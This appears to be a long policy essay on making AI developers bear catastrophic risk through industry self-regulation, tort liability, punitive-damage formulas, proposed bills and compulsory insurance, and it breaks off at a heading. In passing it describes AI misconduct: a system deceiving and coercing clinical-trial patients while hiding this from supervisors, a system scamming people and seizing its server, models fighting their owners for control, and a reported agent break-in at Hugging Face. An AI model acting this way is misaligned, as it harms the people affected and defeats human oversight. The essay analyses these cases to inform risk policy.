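Harm to strangers can still cost developers money if the public turns against the whole industry. Mint reports that Anthropic warns investors that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI could trigger broad reputational damage", even if its own models were not involved. In Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters at the University of Bath, argues that AI companies are vulnerable to one another's mistakes and should learn from what American nuclear operators did in 1979.

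In 1979, a fairly minor cooling fault at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania led to a partial meltdown. Investigators found flaws in the instruments and alarms, and poor emergency training. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979. Two polls cannot show how much of that fall the accident caused, but the backlash hurt companies that had nothing to do with the plant. Trout recounts that when the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer and embarrassing evidence about both companies began to come out, other operators pressed them to settle.

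In December 1979 the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspectors visit plants and give each operator a report card and recommendations. It also does research and shares good practice. INPO relies mainly on peer pressure, backed by the government's nuclear regulator. It once got a plant owner's two top executives removed by leaking damaging information to the regulator, which could revoke the company's licence. INPO's inspections later began to affect insurance premiums too, because the industry's mutual insurer, which the operators own, requires INPO membership and uses the findings to set prices. Trout considers this unusually effective industry self-regulation.

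Operators needed something like INPO because companies that share a reputation can free-ride on each other's precautions. Suppose five AI developers would each lose $200 billion, or $1 trillion in total, if any one of them caused a disaster. A precaution that cut one developer's chance of causing it by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $1 billion to the industry, but only $200 million to the developer that paid for it. If it cost $500 million, the developer would skip it. The other four would want to make it take the precaution, but they would need to see what it was doing and have some way to punish it.

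From 1975 a federal law made nuclear operators share the cost of a major accident at any plant, which gave them good reason to set up such a body. Yet Trout notes that they created no effective one until after Three Mile Island. The threat to their common interests was apparently not enough until they had seen an accident. This seriously weakens the argument that reputation already restrains AI developers, because their first big accident might do far more harm than Three Mile Island did.

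AI companies have taken a few steps in the same direction. Several belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body that Trout thinks is still very far from resembling INPO. Live Science reports that Elon Musk has suggested peer review before the release of advanced models, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. OpenAI has held back a model after poor results in safety tests. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but Mowshowitz interprets its prospectus to mean that it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. One would expect this from a company that would take all the losses from its own delay but share the benefit with its rivals.

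Peer review would also be harder in AI. Most American nuclear operators in 1979 were utilities with regional monopolies, so they lost little by letting one another's engineers inspect their plants. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. Bhardwaj points out that nuclear material is easier to count than algorithms, and that a nuclear plant is harder to hide than a trained model's files. American developers need no operating licence that a regulator could revoke, and an agreement among competitors to delay their products could break antitrust law. Bhardwaj accepts that companies might use talk of safety to hold back rivals or to avoid binding rules.

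Developers might even expect help after a disaster. Trout thinks governments increasingly regard AI as critical to the economy and national security, which may make them more inclined to rescue the industry than to punish it. The more confident developers are of a rescue, the less they have to fear from a competitor's accident. Trout briefly examines the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, where such help seems to have been quite limited, although the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency services.

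## The view that courts can charge developers for catastrophes that cannot be compensated

Because nobody can collect damages after an extinction, a court could make a developer pay for that risk earlier, when its model does modest harm in a way that might have gone much worse. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has developed this idea in the most detail. It would require large changes in the law, because victims of an AI accident may currently struggle to recover even their own losses.

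### What a victim has to prove

The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan expects tort law, which covers most civil wrongs other than breach of contract, to govern frontier AI in the United States until legislators pass stronger safety rules. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil describes three ways an injured person could sue a developer.

To win a negligence claim, the victim would have to name a reasonable precaution that the developer skipped and that would have prevented the injury. That is hard when nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably safe. The victim is also unlikely to win by arguing that the developer should never have built the model, because courts keep the question narrow. After a road accident, for example, they ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians.

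Product liability applies only to what a company sells, so it would not cover a model that escaped while its developer was using it in-house. Courts might also decide that an AI system is a service rather than a product. Even if they treat it as a product, the victim will usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, which Weil thinks is nearly as hard as proving negligence.

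The third route is strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Weil thinks judges could put the training and deployment of unpredictable AI models in this category, but he doesn't expect them to do so unless someone persuades them that the danger is real.

On any of these routes, the victim must show that the model caused the injury and that the general type of harm was foreseeable. Developers who warn the public about dangerous AI would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable, but they can argue that the particular way a model went wrong was. The outcome depends on how broadly a judge defines what had to be foreseeable.

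If a terrorist used a model to make a virus, the developer would argue that the terrorist's crime was the legal cause of the deaths. American courts often accept this argument when the crime was unexpected, but are less likely to when the defendant should have guarded against that very danger. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, thinks a company that published its model's files could plausibly be liable for an attack by terrorists who modified the model. In his example of a causal chain too long for any court to hold Meta liable, Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it and begin to catch up, OpenAI hurries in response, and OpenAI's next system does harm.

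American law also undervalues deaths. A victim's estate can usually claim for medical bills and suffering before death, and relatives can claim for lost income and care. But in almost every state, nobody can claim for what the victim's life was worth to the victim. If courts applied this rule literally, a developer that caused a quick and painless human extinction would owe no damages. Weil doubts any court would apply it that way, but wants states to change the rule.

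European law relies more on product liability. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims prove that a developer's fault had caused their injuries, but withdrew it in 2025. A new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by a defect even if they were careful. The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, although a court can presume a defect or a link that seems likely but is too technical to prove. Misuse by a third party doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes if a defect also contributed to the harm. The directive covers death, injury and damage to private property, but not purely financial losses or damage to property used only for business, which could be most of the cost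 of a large cyberattack. It provides for compensation, but not for the punitive damages that Weil's proposal needs.

### Weil's formula

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% risk of an uninsurable catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage on average. The expected harm is $2 billion, so Weil would have the developer pay each patient another $20 million.

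He would combine these punitive damages with strict liability, so that patients would not have to prove carelessness. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives a formula for S, the punitive award to one victim:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, judged at the time the developer trained or deployed the system. CP is this victim's ordinary damages, and CT is the total ordinary damages the developer should have expected the system to cause. EP is an elasticity that measures how much precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1, and if they reduce that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity across all the injuries the system could cause.

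All the patients in the trial suffered the same kind of injury, so the last fraction is 1 and each receives $2 billion × ($100,000 / $10 million), or $20 million. Suppose the system also made careless billing errors that cost another hundred people $100,000 each. Fixing the deception would reduce the catastrophic risk proportionally (EP = 1), while fixing the billing errors would do much less (EP = 0.2), so the average is 0.6. Each deceived patient would then receive about $16.7 million and each victim of a billing error about $3.3 million. The developer would still pay $2 billion in total. If it had halved the catastrophic risk before release, it would have paid $1 billion less, even if all the same injuries had happened.

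N includes only harm above the most a developer could pay or insure. Weil told AXRP that liability policies seem to stop at around $10 billion. He said he would set this threshold low at first and raise it for developers that could prove they had more coverage.

But the developer also has to be able to pay the punitive award. The illustrative developer is worth $1.3 trillion and has a 0.2% yearly chance of causing $8 quadrillion of harm by killing everyone. After a suitable small accident, it would owe $16 trillion in punitive damages. Halving the risk would reduce the bill to $8 trillion, which it couldn't pay either, so the threat of punitive damages would still give it no reason to spend $2 billion on the precaution. For a company of that size, reducing extinction risk lowers the amount it would actually pay only once the risk is below about 1 in 6,000. Weil's own example of an extinction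 risk is 1 in a million, which would add $8 billion, an amount the company could pay. He accepts that if the risk were as high as 50%, the award would be too large.

When the risk is high, the scheme would work more like a threat to close the company after its first bad accident. That might well persuade a developer not to release the model. A developer that released it anyway would have a very strong reason to avoid the accident, but hardly any reason to reduce the risk of extinction.

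### Developers that suppress small accidents

Weil concedes the main objection to his proposal, which concerns warning shots and applies even when the developer can pay. A developer might stop its system from deceiving patients without making it any less likely to deceive people when more is at stake.

Suppose the accident in the clinical trial had a 50% chance of happening, and a cheap patch would lower that to 5% without changing the 0.2% risk of catastrophe. If courts charged $2 billion whenever the accident happened, the patch would cut the developer's expected punitive damages from $1 billion to $100 million.

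Weil's formula, if applied strictly, removes that saving. CT is the ordinary harm that the developer should have expected, which the patch lowers from $5 million to $500,000. Because the formula divides by CT, the punitive damages after an accident would rise from $4 billion to $40 billion, and the developer's expected bill would be $2 billion with or without the patch. However, the jury would have to know how unlikely the accident had been. Weil suggests estimating CT from the harm the system actually did, but that would be $10 million in both cases, so the developer would again be rewarded for suppressing accidents. If the developer suppressed every accident, no version of the formula would help, because there would be no plaintiff.

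Weil's second reply, in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, is that punitive damages should be available only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. He therefore wants the formula to put heavy weight on elasticity. As written, it doesn't quite do this, because the fraction EP/EA only compares injuries with one another. If every accident a system could cause had an elasticity of 0.2, the fraction would be 1 and the developer would owe the full $2 billion, even though it could prevent those accidents without doing much about the catastrophe. Replacing the fraction with EP alone would reduce the charge to $400 million. The developer would then gain less by suppressing accidents, but $1.6 billion of expected harm would go uncharged.

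*Litigating Catastrophe*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that lawsuits reduce catastrophic risk when no regulatory scheme addresses it and the suit targets both whoever creates the risk and its underlying cause. Under the opposite conditions, lawsuits can increase the risk. A suit under Weil's scheme would target the right company, but whether it reached the underlying cause would depend on the elasticity.

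Some dangerous failures would probably be hard to suppress. Weil's other example is a failed takeover, in which a system scams people to build up resources and perhaps seizes the server it runs on before anyone shuts it down. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which may be a real near miss of roughly this sort. A developer can't easily train away such behaviour only in the cases that outsiders would notice, unless the model can tell those cases from others. Whether a given model can do this is a technical question, and it matters more to this argument than the law of damages does.

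### Whether a jury could estimate the risk

Weil would estimate N from tests of the model. Experts would list the paths by which the model could cause a catastrophe, and for each one estimate the chance that the model was capable of it and the chance that a capable model would do it. If those were 10% and 2%, the risk from that path would be 0.2%. Adding up the expected harm from every listed path gives a minimum for N, since the list will be incomplete. The jury would have to ignore hindsight and ask what a reasonable developer would have estimated before release.

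Weil isn't very worried about jury mistakes, because a developer that expects juries to be right on average will expect to pay about the right amount. But each side would bring its own experts, and if the victims' expert put the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 1% and the developer's expert put it at 0.001%, the jury would be choosing between $10 billion and $10 million. Errors of that size don't average out when the largest awards are uncollectable. A company worth $5 billion that faced an even chance of a $10 billion award or no award would expect to lose $2.5 billion, half of the $5 billion average award.

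Trout predicts that courts' estimates would be ad hoc and vary greatly, and that developers might find that spending on good lawyers pays off more reliably than spending on safety. In the clinical trial example, persuading the jury that the risk was 0.1% rather than 0.2% would save the developer $1 billion, exactly as much as halving the risk would.

Weil answers that anyone who sets AI policy has to estimate the danger, at least implicitly, and that a jury would do so later than a regulator, with a real failure to examine. The jury would therefore have more information, but a regulator can require a useful precaution without deciding whether the risk is 0.2% or 0.02%. Under Weil's formula, that difference would change the award tenfold.

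The elasticities look even harder to estimate, because they concern how a precaution would have affected a disaster that didn't happen. Investigators could partly estimate them by applying the developer's repair to a copy of the model and repeating the tests. If the repaired copy treated patients honestly but still lied in other settings, the elasticity would be low. A jury could probably use such evidence to distinguish deception from billing errors, but it is hard to imagine one distinguishing an elasticity of 0.4 from one of 0.6, even though the higher figure would raise the award by half.

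A judge would also have to allow punitive damages. American courts normally require malice or recklessness, and even ordinary carelessness will be difficult to prove against AI developers. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensatory damages would be constitutional, and in Weil's example the multiple is 200. Weil thinks a statute that warned developers in advance might satisfy the courts, but he doesn't expect judges to make the change themselves. Polinsky and Shavell argued long ago that punitive damages should make up for the cases in which a wrongdoer escapes paying, but their argument has had little effect on the courts.

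### Hanson's simpler version

In *Foom Liability* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson had already suggested a formula that leaves a jury much less to estimate. "Foom" is slang for an AI system that improves itself very rapidly, and in Hanson's scenario the system also escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. He expects many near misses for every such disaster, because so many specific things must happen for one to occur. He is less worried about the scenario than some, and wanted a policy that would help a lot if the risk is high and cost little if it is low.

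Hanson would impose strict liability for certain harms done through AI, require insurance, and set damages at

D = (M + H) × F^k

where H is the victims' harm, M is a fixed sum, F is a multiplier greater than 1, and k is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm. The conditions are that the system:

- was improving itself;
- acted as an agent;
- had a wide range of tasks;
- deceived people intentionally;
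- had owners who monitored it negligently;
- had undergone a great change in its values;
- fought its owners for control of itself;
- stole property from people other than its owners.

Hanson does not set values for M and F. If M were $10 million and F were 3, the developer would owe $540 million for the clinical trial, assuming $10 million of harm and perhaps three conditions met. If all eight conditions were met, the developer would owe about $131 billion for the same harm.

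Because M is above zero, a developer would owe damages under Hanson's formula even for a near miss that hurt nobody, provided that someone had the right to sue. Under Weil's formula, the developer would owe nothing. But Hanson's damages don't depend on how capable the system was, so the developer of a weak system that lied to its users would owe as much as the developer of a very dangerous one that did the same harm and met the same conditions.

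Weil thinks Hanson's formula is fairly arbitrary, since it weights all the conditions equally and several of them are matters of degree. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked him about a compromise in which experts would design a fixed rule that approximated Weil's formula and left juries little discretion. Weil said such a rule would be very valuable and a legislature could enact it, but he didn't think the technical work was far enough along.

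Hanson's idea appealed to some people who disagree strongly about AI. Hanson quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, as saying he "could see it actually helping" if countries enforced it worldwide. A reply on the forum LessWrong recommended it as a modest improvement on any likely pause or ban.

### Making rivals pay what a bankrupt developer cannot

In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman proposes that the other frontier developers cover what a bankrupt one can't pay. This would increase the money available without changing the rules on who is liable. He models the proposal on American state insurance guaranty associations, through which the other insurers in a state help pay a failed insurer's policyholders. As the title suggests, the aim is to give developers a reason to watch one another beforehand.

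Suppose a developer worth $200 billion causes $1 trillion of damage. Four rivals owe the remaining $800 billion, divided by how risky each is into shares of $320 billion, $240 billion, $160 billion and $80 billion. The first developer loses $200 billion, just as it would today, so its own financial reason to be careful hasn't changed. Any improvement has to come from pressure by the other four.

Even the most exposed company would owe only 40% of the remainder, so each might leave that work to the others, as companies that share a reputation can free-ride on each other's precautions. Friedman expects them to agree on audits and safety practices, or to form a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done. The mutual could offer its higher layers of cover only to members that took extra precautions, and use its premiums to pay for the inspections.

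Such agreements might break antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive, because courts would weigh their benefits against the damage to competition, but he would write an exemption into the statute to be sure. The exemption would be hard to draft because an agreement to delay a risky model reduces the members' liability but also protects sales of their existing models. An exemption for sharing safety research, which Weil also favours, is less likely to limit competition in this way.

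Friedman would estimate riskiness from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. These are easy to measure but mostly reflect a developer's size. A company that doubled its spending on safety would owe the same share as before. Trout makes this criticism of the fees that American nuclear operators paid for government protection. The fees depended on a plant's maximum power output, so they gave operators no reason to run it more safely. A formula that included the results of outside safety tests would give developers more reason to improve safety, if they couldn't game the tests.

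Friedman's simplest rule for stopping developers from relying on their rivals' money is that the rivals pay nothing until the responsible company has used up all its own assets. He then considers exceptions, such as rescuing a company that was close to a safety breakthrough, which he would have repay its rivals over time. Even so, every frontier developer could claim to be close to such a breakthrough, and one that expected to be rescued would have less to fear from an accident.

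The industry's combined wealth also limits how much developers could pay. Weil estimates in a comment that making several parties jointly liable raises the largest payable loss by less than a factor of ten. Five companies like the illustrative developer would be worth $6.5 trillion, well short of the $16 trillion that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States. If a disaster halved the value of the four companies that hadn't caused it, those four could contribute only $2.6 trillion. Friedman's plan would therefore help most with losses somewhat larger than one developer can pay, and it would not help with extinction.

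### What legislators have taken up

The proposed laws mostly borrow Weil's strict liability and leave out the punitive damages. The clearest example is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill that the institute, which campaigns on dangers from AI, wrote for state legislatures. It declares frontier AI development abnormally dangerous and makes developers strictly liable if their models:

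- kill at least 100 people;
- seriously injure or sicken at least 500;
- do more than $1 billion of damage to property;
- significantly disrupt critical infrastructure.

Under the bill, the deaths, injuries and property damage can add up over twelve months. Developers couldn't escape liability by showing that the model had acted on its own, or use contracts to pass the cost to their customers. A company that published a model's files would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes involving the model. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues in its summary of the case for the bill that victims can't be expected to prove carelessness when the evidence is in the developers' laboratories, where they can't get it.

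The bill would help people recover damages from a solvent developer after a large disaster. But it has no formula for catastrophes that didn't happen, and Weil's clinical trial, with a hundred injured patients and $10 million of harm, is far below its thresholds. A rival developer would be jointly liable only if it had helped to build the model in question.

Rhode Island has considered liability for smaller harms. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), introduced in February as bill H 8052, would make developers strictly liable for harm to people who weren't using the model, according to the Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026), which opposes the bill. A developer could avoid paying by proving that its system had met the standard of care expected of a human doing the same job, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Weil endorsed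 an earlier version of the bill, which excluded harm caused by a user's negligence or deliberate acts, according to a Rhode Island General Assembly press release. Under that exclusion, a developer would not have been liable for harm that a terrorist deliberately caused with its model's help.

Gilrein (2026), testifying for the technology trade group TechNet, objected that holding developers liable however careful they are removes their incentive to invest in safety. In the standard economic model, the incentive remains for harm that a developer can pay for, because each accident it prevents saves it money. The objection is stronger for losses beyond a developer's means, for which Shavell showed that a negligence rule can encourage more care. In March 2026 a committee recommended holding the bill for further study.

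Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill in September 2025 that would let people bring product-liability claims against AI developers under federal law (Leake Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*). No legislature appears to have enacted Weil's punitive damages or Friedman's shared liability. Weil was still arguing for his scheme at Harvard in February 2026 (Harvard College, 2026). He concedes that when American legislatures change the law on injury claims, they almost always make it harder to sue. He thinks the scheme would have a better chance if politicians began to seriously consider banning the largest models, because making developers pay for the risks they take would then look like the moderate option.

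## The view that compulsory insurance can price catastrophic risk in advance

Advocates of compulsory insurance want insurers to estimate the chance that an AI developer will cause a catastrophe, set its premium accordingly, and lower the premium as the developer becomes safer. The developer would pay this premium every year, even if nothing went wrong, whereas it would pay punitive damages only after its model had injured someone. No one could collect on a policy after extinction, so the fair premium for it is zero, and nearly all the proposals concern losses that humanity would survive.

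### Premiums that fall with the risk

Suppose two small developers each have $500 million and a 2% chance every year of doing $2 billion of harm to strangers. Precautions costing each developer $12 million a year would halve that chance. They are worth taking because they would prevent an expected $20 million of harm a year. But each developer can lose only $500 million, so the precautions would save it an average of just $5 million a year, and neither developer takes them.

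Now suppose that the law makes both developers carry $2 billion of liability insurance and that premiums equal expected claims. (Real premiums would be higher, to cover the insurer's costs and profit.) A developer without the precautions pays 2% of $2 billion, or $40 million a year. If the other developer takes the precautions and shows the insurer that it has, its premium falls to $20 million. Even after paying for the precautions, it is $8 million a year better off than its rival.

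Neither developer would buy this policy voluntarily, because without it a careless developer expects to lose only $10 million a year, 2% of everything it has. Trout therefore thinks insurance can correct the incentives of judgment-proof firms only if the law requires it.

Shavell found that compulsory cover helps only if the insurer can observe the policyholder's precautions. If it can't, both developers will pay the same premium, and the policy will remove even the $5 million incentive each had to be careful.

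The largest developers could pay $2 billion themselves, so they are not judgment-proof for a loss of that size. In Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest AI companies are still willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, although nobody sells that much. For these companies, Trout has a different argument based on the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. Similarly, the developer that builds the most powerful systems fastest is probably the one that most underestimates their dangers.

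A developer that put its yearly chance of a $2 billion accident at 0.01% would expect to lose $200,000 a year, and might well ignore the risk. If an insurer put the chance at 2%, it would charge the developer $40 million a year. This only helps if the insurer's estimate is better than the developer's. Trout thinks it often would be, because insurers that underestimate risks lose money and learn to charge extra for uncertainty. But neither insurers nor developers have much experience of AI catastrophes to learn from.

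A discount's effect is also limited because it can't be larger than the premium. A $40 million premium is less than half a day's sales for Anthropic. Saving that much could pay for more testing, but it would give the company almost no reason to delay a profitable model by a month.

### What nuclear operators have to carry

American nuclear plants have worked under a scheme of this kind since 1957, when the Price-Anderson Act capped what operators would owe the public after an accident, to encourage private investment in nuclear power. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the owners of each site now have to buy $500 million of private liability cover. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. In 2025 the average annual premium for a single-reactor site was about $1.1 million, or 0.2% of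 the cover. The $500 million is a lifetime limit for the site, according to American Nuclear Insurers, so one large claim could use it up.

Operators pay for the second layer only after an accident. If the damage exceeds $500 million, every licensed operator in the country owes an equal share of the excess for each of its reactors, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, this layer can provide about $15 billion. Under the federal regulations published in the eCFR, an operator pays at most $24.7 million per reactor per year for one accident, so collecting the full amount could take seven years. If that isn't enough, operators can owe another 5%, which brings the total for both layers to a little over $16 billion. Congress would then have to decide whether the victims needed more.

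The second layer makes much more money available to victims, but it gives an operator little reason to be careful. Suppose a company with one reactor caused an accident that did $10.5 billion of damage. The company would owe about $105 million of the $10 billion excess, the same amount it would owe if another company's plant had caused the accident. The incentive to be careful has to come from something else, such as the prospect of losing the plant or its licence.

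According to Trout, American Nuclear Insurers has nuclear engineers on its permanent staff, inspects plants regularly, and adjusts each premium based on the inspection ratings. But a site with one reactor could save at most $1.1 million a year by being safer, which is tiny compared with the cost of running a nuclear plant, so the inspections probably matter more than the discount.

Three Mile Island is the best-known test of the scheme. The insurers had $140 million available in 1979, and adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. Some families later returned what they hadn't spent. The NRC puts the insurers' total cost at about $71 million, including legal costs, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. The insurers served the victims well, but the accident did fairly little harm outside the plant, so their response is not evidence of how well the scheme would handle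 a $16 billion disaster.

The most obvious difference for AI is that fewer companies would share the cost. If five frontier developers had to raise the same $15 billion after an accident, each would owe $3 billion. That is about a month's sales for Anthropic, but it could bankrupt a smaller developer that had done nothing wrong.

### Trout's adaptation for AI developers

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes applying much of the nuclear model to Critical AI Occurrences, which are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers might define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or what the event harmed (such as a power grid). Trout intends the scheme for losses that are catastrophic but still insurable.

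The developer would be strictly liable for these events, with only a few defences, such as that a victim had wrongfully caused the harm. Since near misses count, it could be a Critical AI Occurrence if a model escaped and did $10 million of damage before anyone stopped it. The developer would owe the $10 million but, unlike under Weil's proposal, nothing extra for the disaster that might have followed.

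Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer. Trout cites research suggesting that developers can usually prevent harm more cheaply than the businesses that use their models, especially as the models become more autonomous. Exclusive liability also makes better use of insurers' limited capacity. If a developer and its customers all held policies against the same accident, insurers would have to set aside capital for each policy. Under Price-Anderson, ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so the exposure is not spread across many policies. The drawback is that a customer who recklessly switched off a model's safeguards might owe its victims nothing.

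The third feature is a cap on what the developer owes. Trout argues that insurance would be prohibitively expensive without one, and that bankruptcy already limits liability in practice. He would set the cap well above what developers could pay and require them to carry insurance. He thinks raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would reduce how much AI developers built without making them more careful.

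These two conditions have become harder to satisfy together. The valuation Anthropic sought is about ten times the $200 billion Trout mentions. For the illustrative developer worth $1.3 trillion, cutting the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $1 billion if liability is unlimited, but only $200 million if liability is limited to $200 billion. Developers seem likely to do more for $1 billion than for $200 million, since some useful precautions, such as delay, cost billions. Trout gives no evidence that they wouldn't.

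Private insurers couldn't cover a $200 billion liability. In his 2025 article, Trout puts the upper limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion. The developer would have to pay any liability above that, up to the cap, from its own assets, or the state would have to help.

### When insurance does more good than harm

In that later article, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout argues that insurance reduces accidents only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that cover encourages. Suppose an uninsured developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and insurance makes it careless enough to raise the chance to 1.5%. The insurer's inspections must then bring the chance below 1% for the insurance to make people safer. Reducing it only to 1.2% would still leave them at greater risk than if the developer were uninsured.

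In the evidence Trout cites, insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes seems to have made companies more careless, but insurance against rare, serious pollution, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, seems to have reduced that pollution. He thinks insurers work harder when a single claim could hurt them badly, and insurance employees told him that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones.

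Weil uses the example of American car insurers, which have to pay when their customers injure other people. They fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. Weil thinks its ratings stay accurate because insurers lose money if they are wrong. Trout, Dattani and Kvist point out in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that the institute dates from 1959, nearly a decade before federal action on car safety. Car insurers see many crashes each year, so they can soon tell whether a safety feature works. But an AI insurer might wait decades for its first catastrophic claim, so it would have to judge precautions by how models behave in tests.

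Insurers can also cut their costs without making anyone safer. Liability insurance pays what a policyholder legally owes, which does not always match the cost of the harm it caused. Trout cites research showing that some insurers coach employers to avoid lawsuits rather than to treat workers fairly. He prefers strict liability partly because it leaves fewer ways to escape a claim. Under a negligence rule, an insurer covering the whole industry might want safety standards to stay low, because courts often decide whether a company was careless by comparing it with its competitors.

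For AI, Trout compares two possible laws. The first would require many AI companies to carry perhaps $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. Insurers would compete for this business, spend little on understanding the risks, wait for claims to come in, and exclude catastrophes wherever the law let them. Trout expects this law to do almost nothing for safety.

The law he prefers would apply only to the few developers at the frontier. It would require them to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophic risks, including attacks on critical infrastructure and biological weapons, from an insurer with a strong financial rating. The policies could not exclude those risks. Because the insurer could lose so much on so few customers, it would have to study the models closely in advance instead of waiting for claims.

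Trout would also ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they insure. Google and Microsoft could otherwise satisfy the law by paying premiums to their own subsidiaries. A developer that paid $150 million to its captive would still own the money, and the captive's staff would have little reason to challenge their employer. The nuclear rules are looser here, since an operator can show that it has adequate resources of its own instead of buying insurance.

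Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI cover for 6% to 10% of the limit each year. He expects hardly anyone to sell cover much above $500 million. If $2 billion of cover cost the same percentage, the premium would be $120 million to $200 million a year. The rate is perhaps 30 to 45 times what a nuclear site with one reactor pays, but the premium would equal only about two days of Anthropic's sales. Trout is probably right that the largest developers could afford it, but for the same reason, a discount would not greatly change what they do.

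The insurer would have more influence through the conditions it set. Under a compulsory scheme, a developer that lost its cover could no longer operate legally, so refusing to insure it would work much like a regulator refusing to grant a licence. Insurers already refuse cyberattack cover to companies that don't use basic protections such as multi-factor authentication. It is much less clear whether an AI insurer would be willing to stop a model worth tens of billions of dollars, and Trout himself thinks that halting AI development because no insurance was available would be a hollow victory.

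### A mutual owned by the developers

To make sure someone sells the cover, Trout would have governments encourage frontier developers to form a mutual insurer and threaten to impose a joint underwriting association if they don't. Under such an association, the state would make existing insurance companies share the risk. Trout expects that to cost developers more, since a mutual returns any surplus to its members. Either way, the whole industry would probably have one insurer, which could fund safety research without worrying that a competitor would copy the results.

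A mutual also has more reason than a captive to monitor the companies it insures. Suppose five developers share losses equally, and one causes $2 billion of damage. That developer pays $400 million and the other four together pay $1.6 billion, so they would want to know beforehand what it was doing. They would also be better than most insurers at finding out, because they employ many of the people who understand these systems. Trout suggests that they could lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear operators have done for safety work in their own industry.

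In September, Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist proposed a mutual for frontier AI companies in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026). With their own money at stake, the members would enforce safety standards, review one another's incidents and pool their safety research. They argue that ordinary liability law won't be enough because courts are slow and poorly equipped to deal with AI. Most cases also end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without experts investigating what went wrong or what the developer could have done differently. A mutual that reviewed its members' incidents would be well placed to investigate this.

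The same three writers often cite the Philadelphia Contributionship, a mutual fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752. Philadelphia's wooden houses stood close together, so one careless owner could burn down the neighbours' homes. The mutual encouraged people to build in brick and helped spread other ways of preventing fires. AI developers have a somewhat similar interest in how careful the others are, because they share a reputation.

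All three have ties to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up backed by the Lloyd's of London insurance market. Kvist, who used to work at Anthropic, and Dattani are co-founders. Trout discloses in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that he is a research fellow there. He says that he finished the research for that piece before he joined, and that AIUC funded neither it nor his 2025 article. Compulsory insurance would probably bring business to companies like AIUC, although a mutual would take some of it away. These ties are a reason to look for support from people with no financial interest in the policy, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

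If frontier developers generally underestimate the danger, as the winner's curse suggests, a mutual they own could underestimate it too. Its members would also all benefit in the short run from low premiums and easy inspections. Trout's requirement that the mutual have a strong financial rating would help somewhat, because an outside agency would have to believe that it could pay its claims.

Five members are also very few for an insurer. If each had a 1% yearly chance of a $2 billion loss, fair premiums would bring in $100 million a year, and the mutual would need 20 years without a claim to save enough for one. It would therefore need a lot of capital at the start or the power to charge its members after an accident. The mutual could cover losses of a few billion dollars, and perhaps tens of billions if its members agreed to large payments afterwards. It would add very little to what a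 trillion-dollar developer could pay after a disaster on the scale of a pandemic.

### Catastrophe bonds

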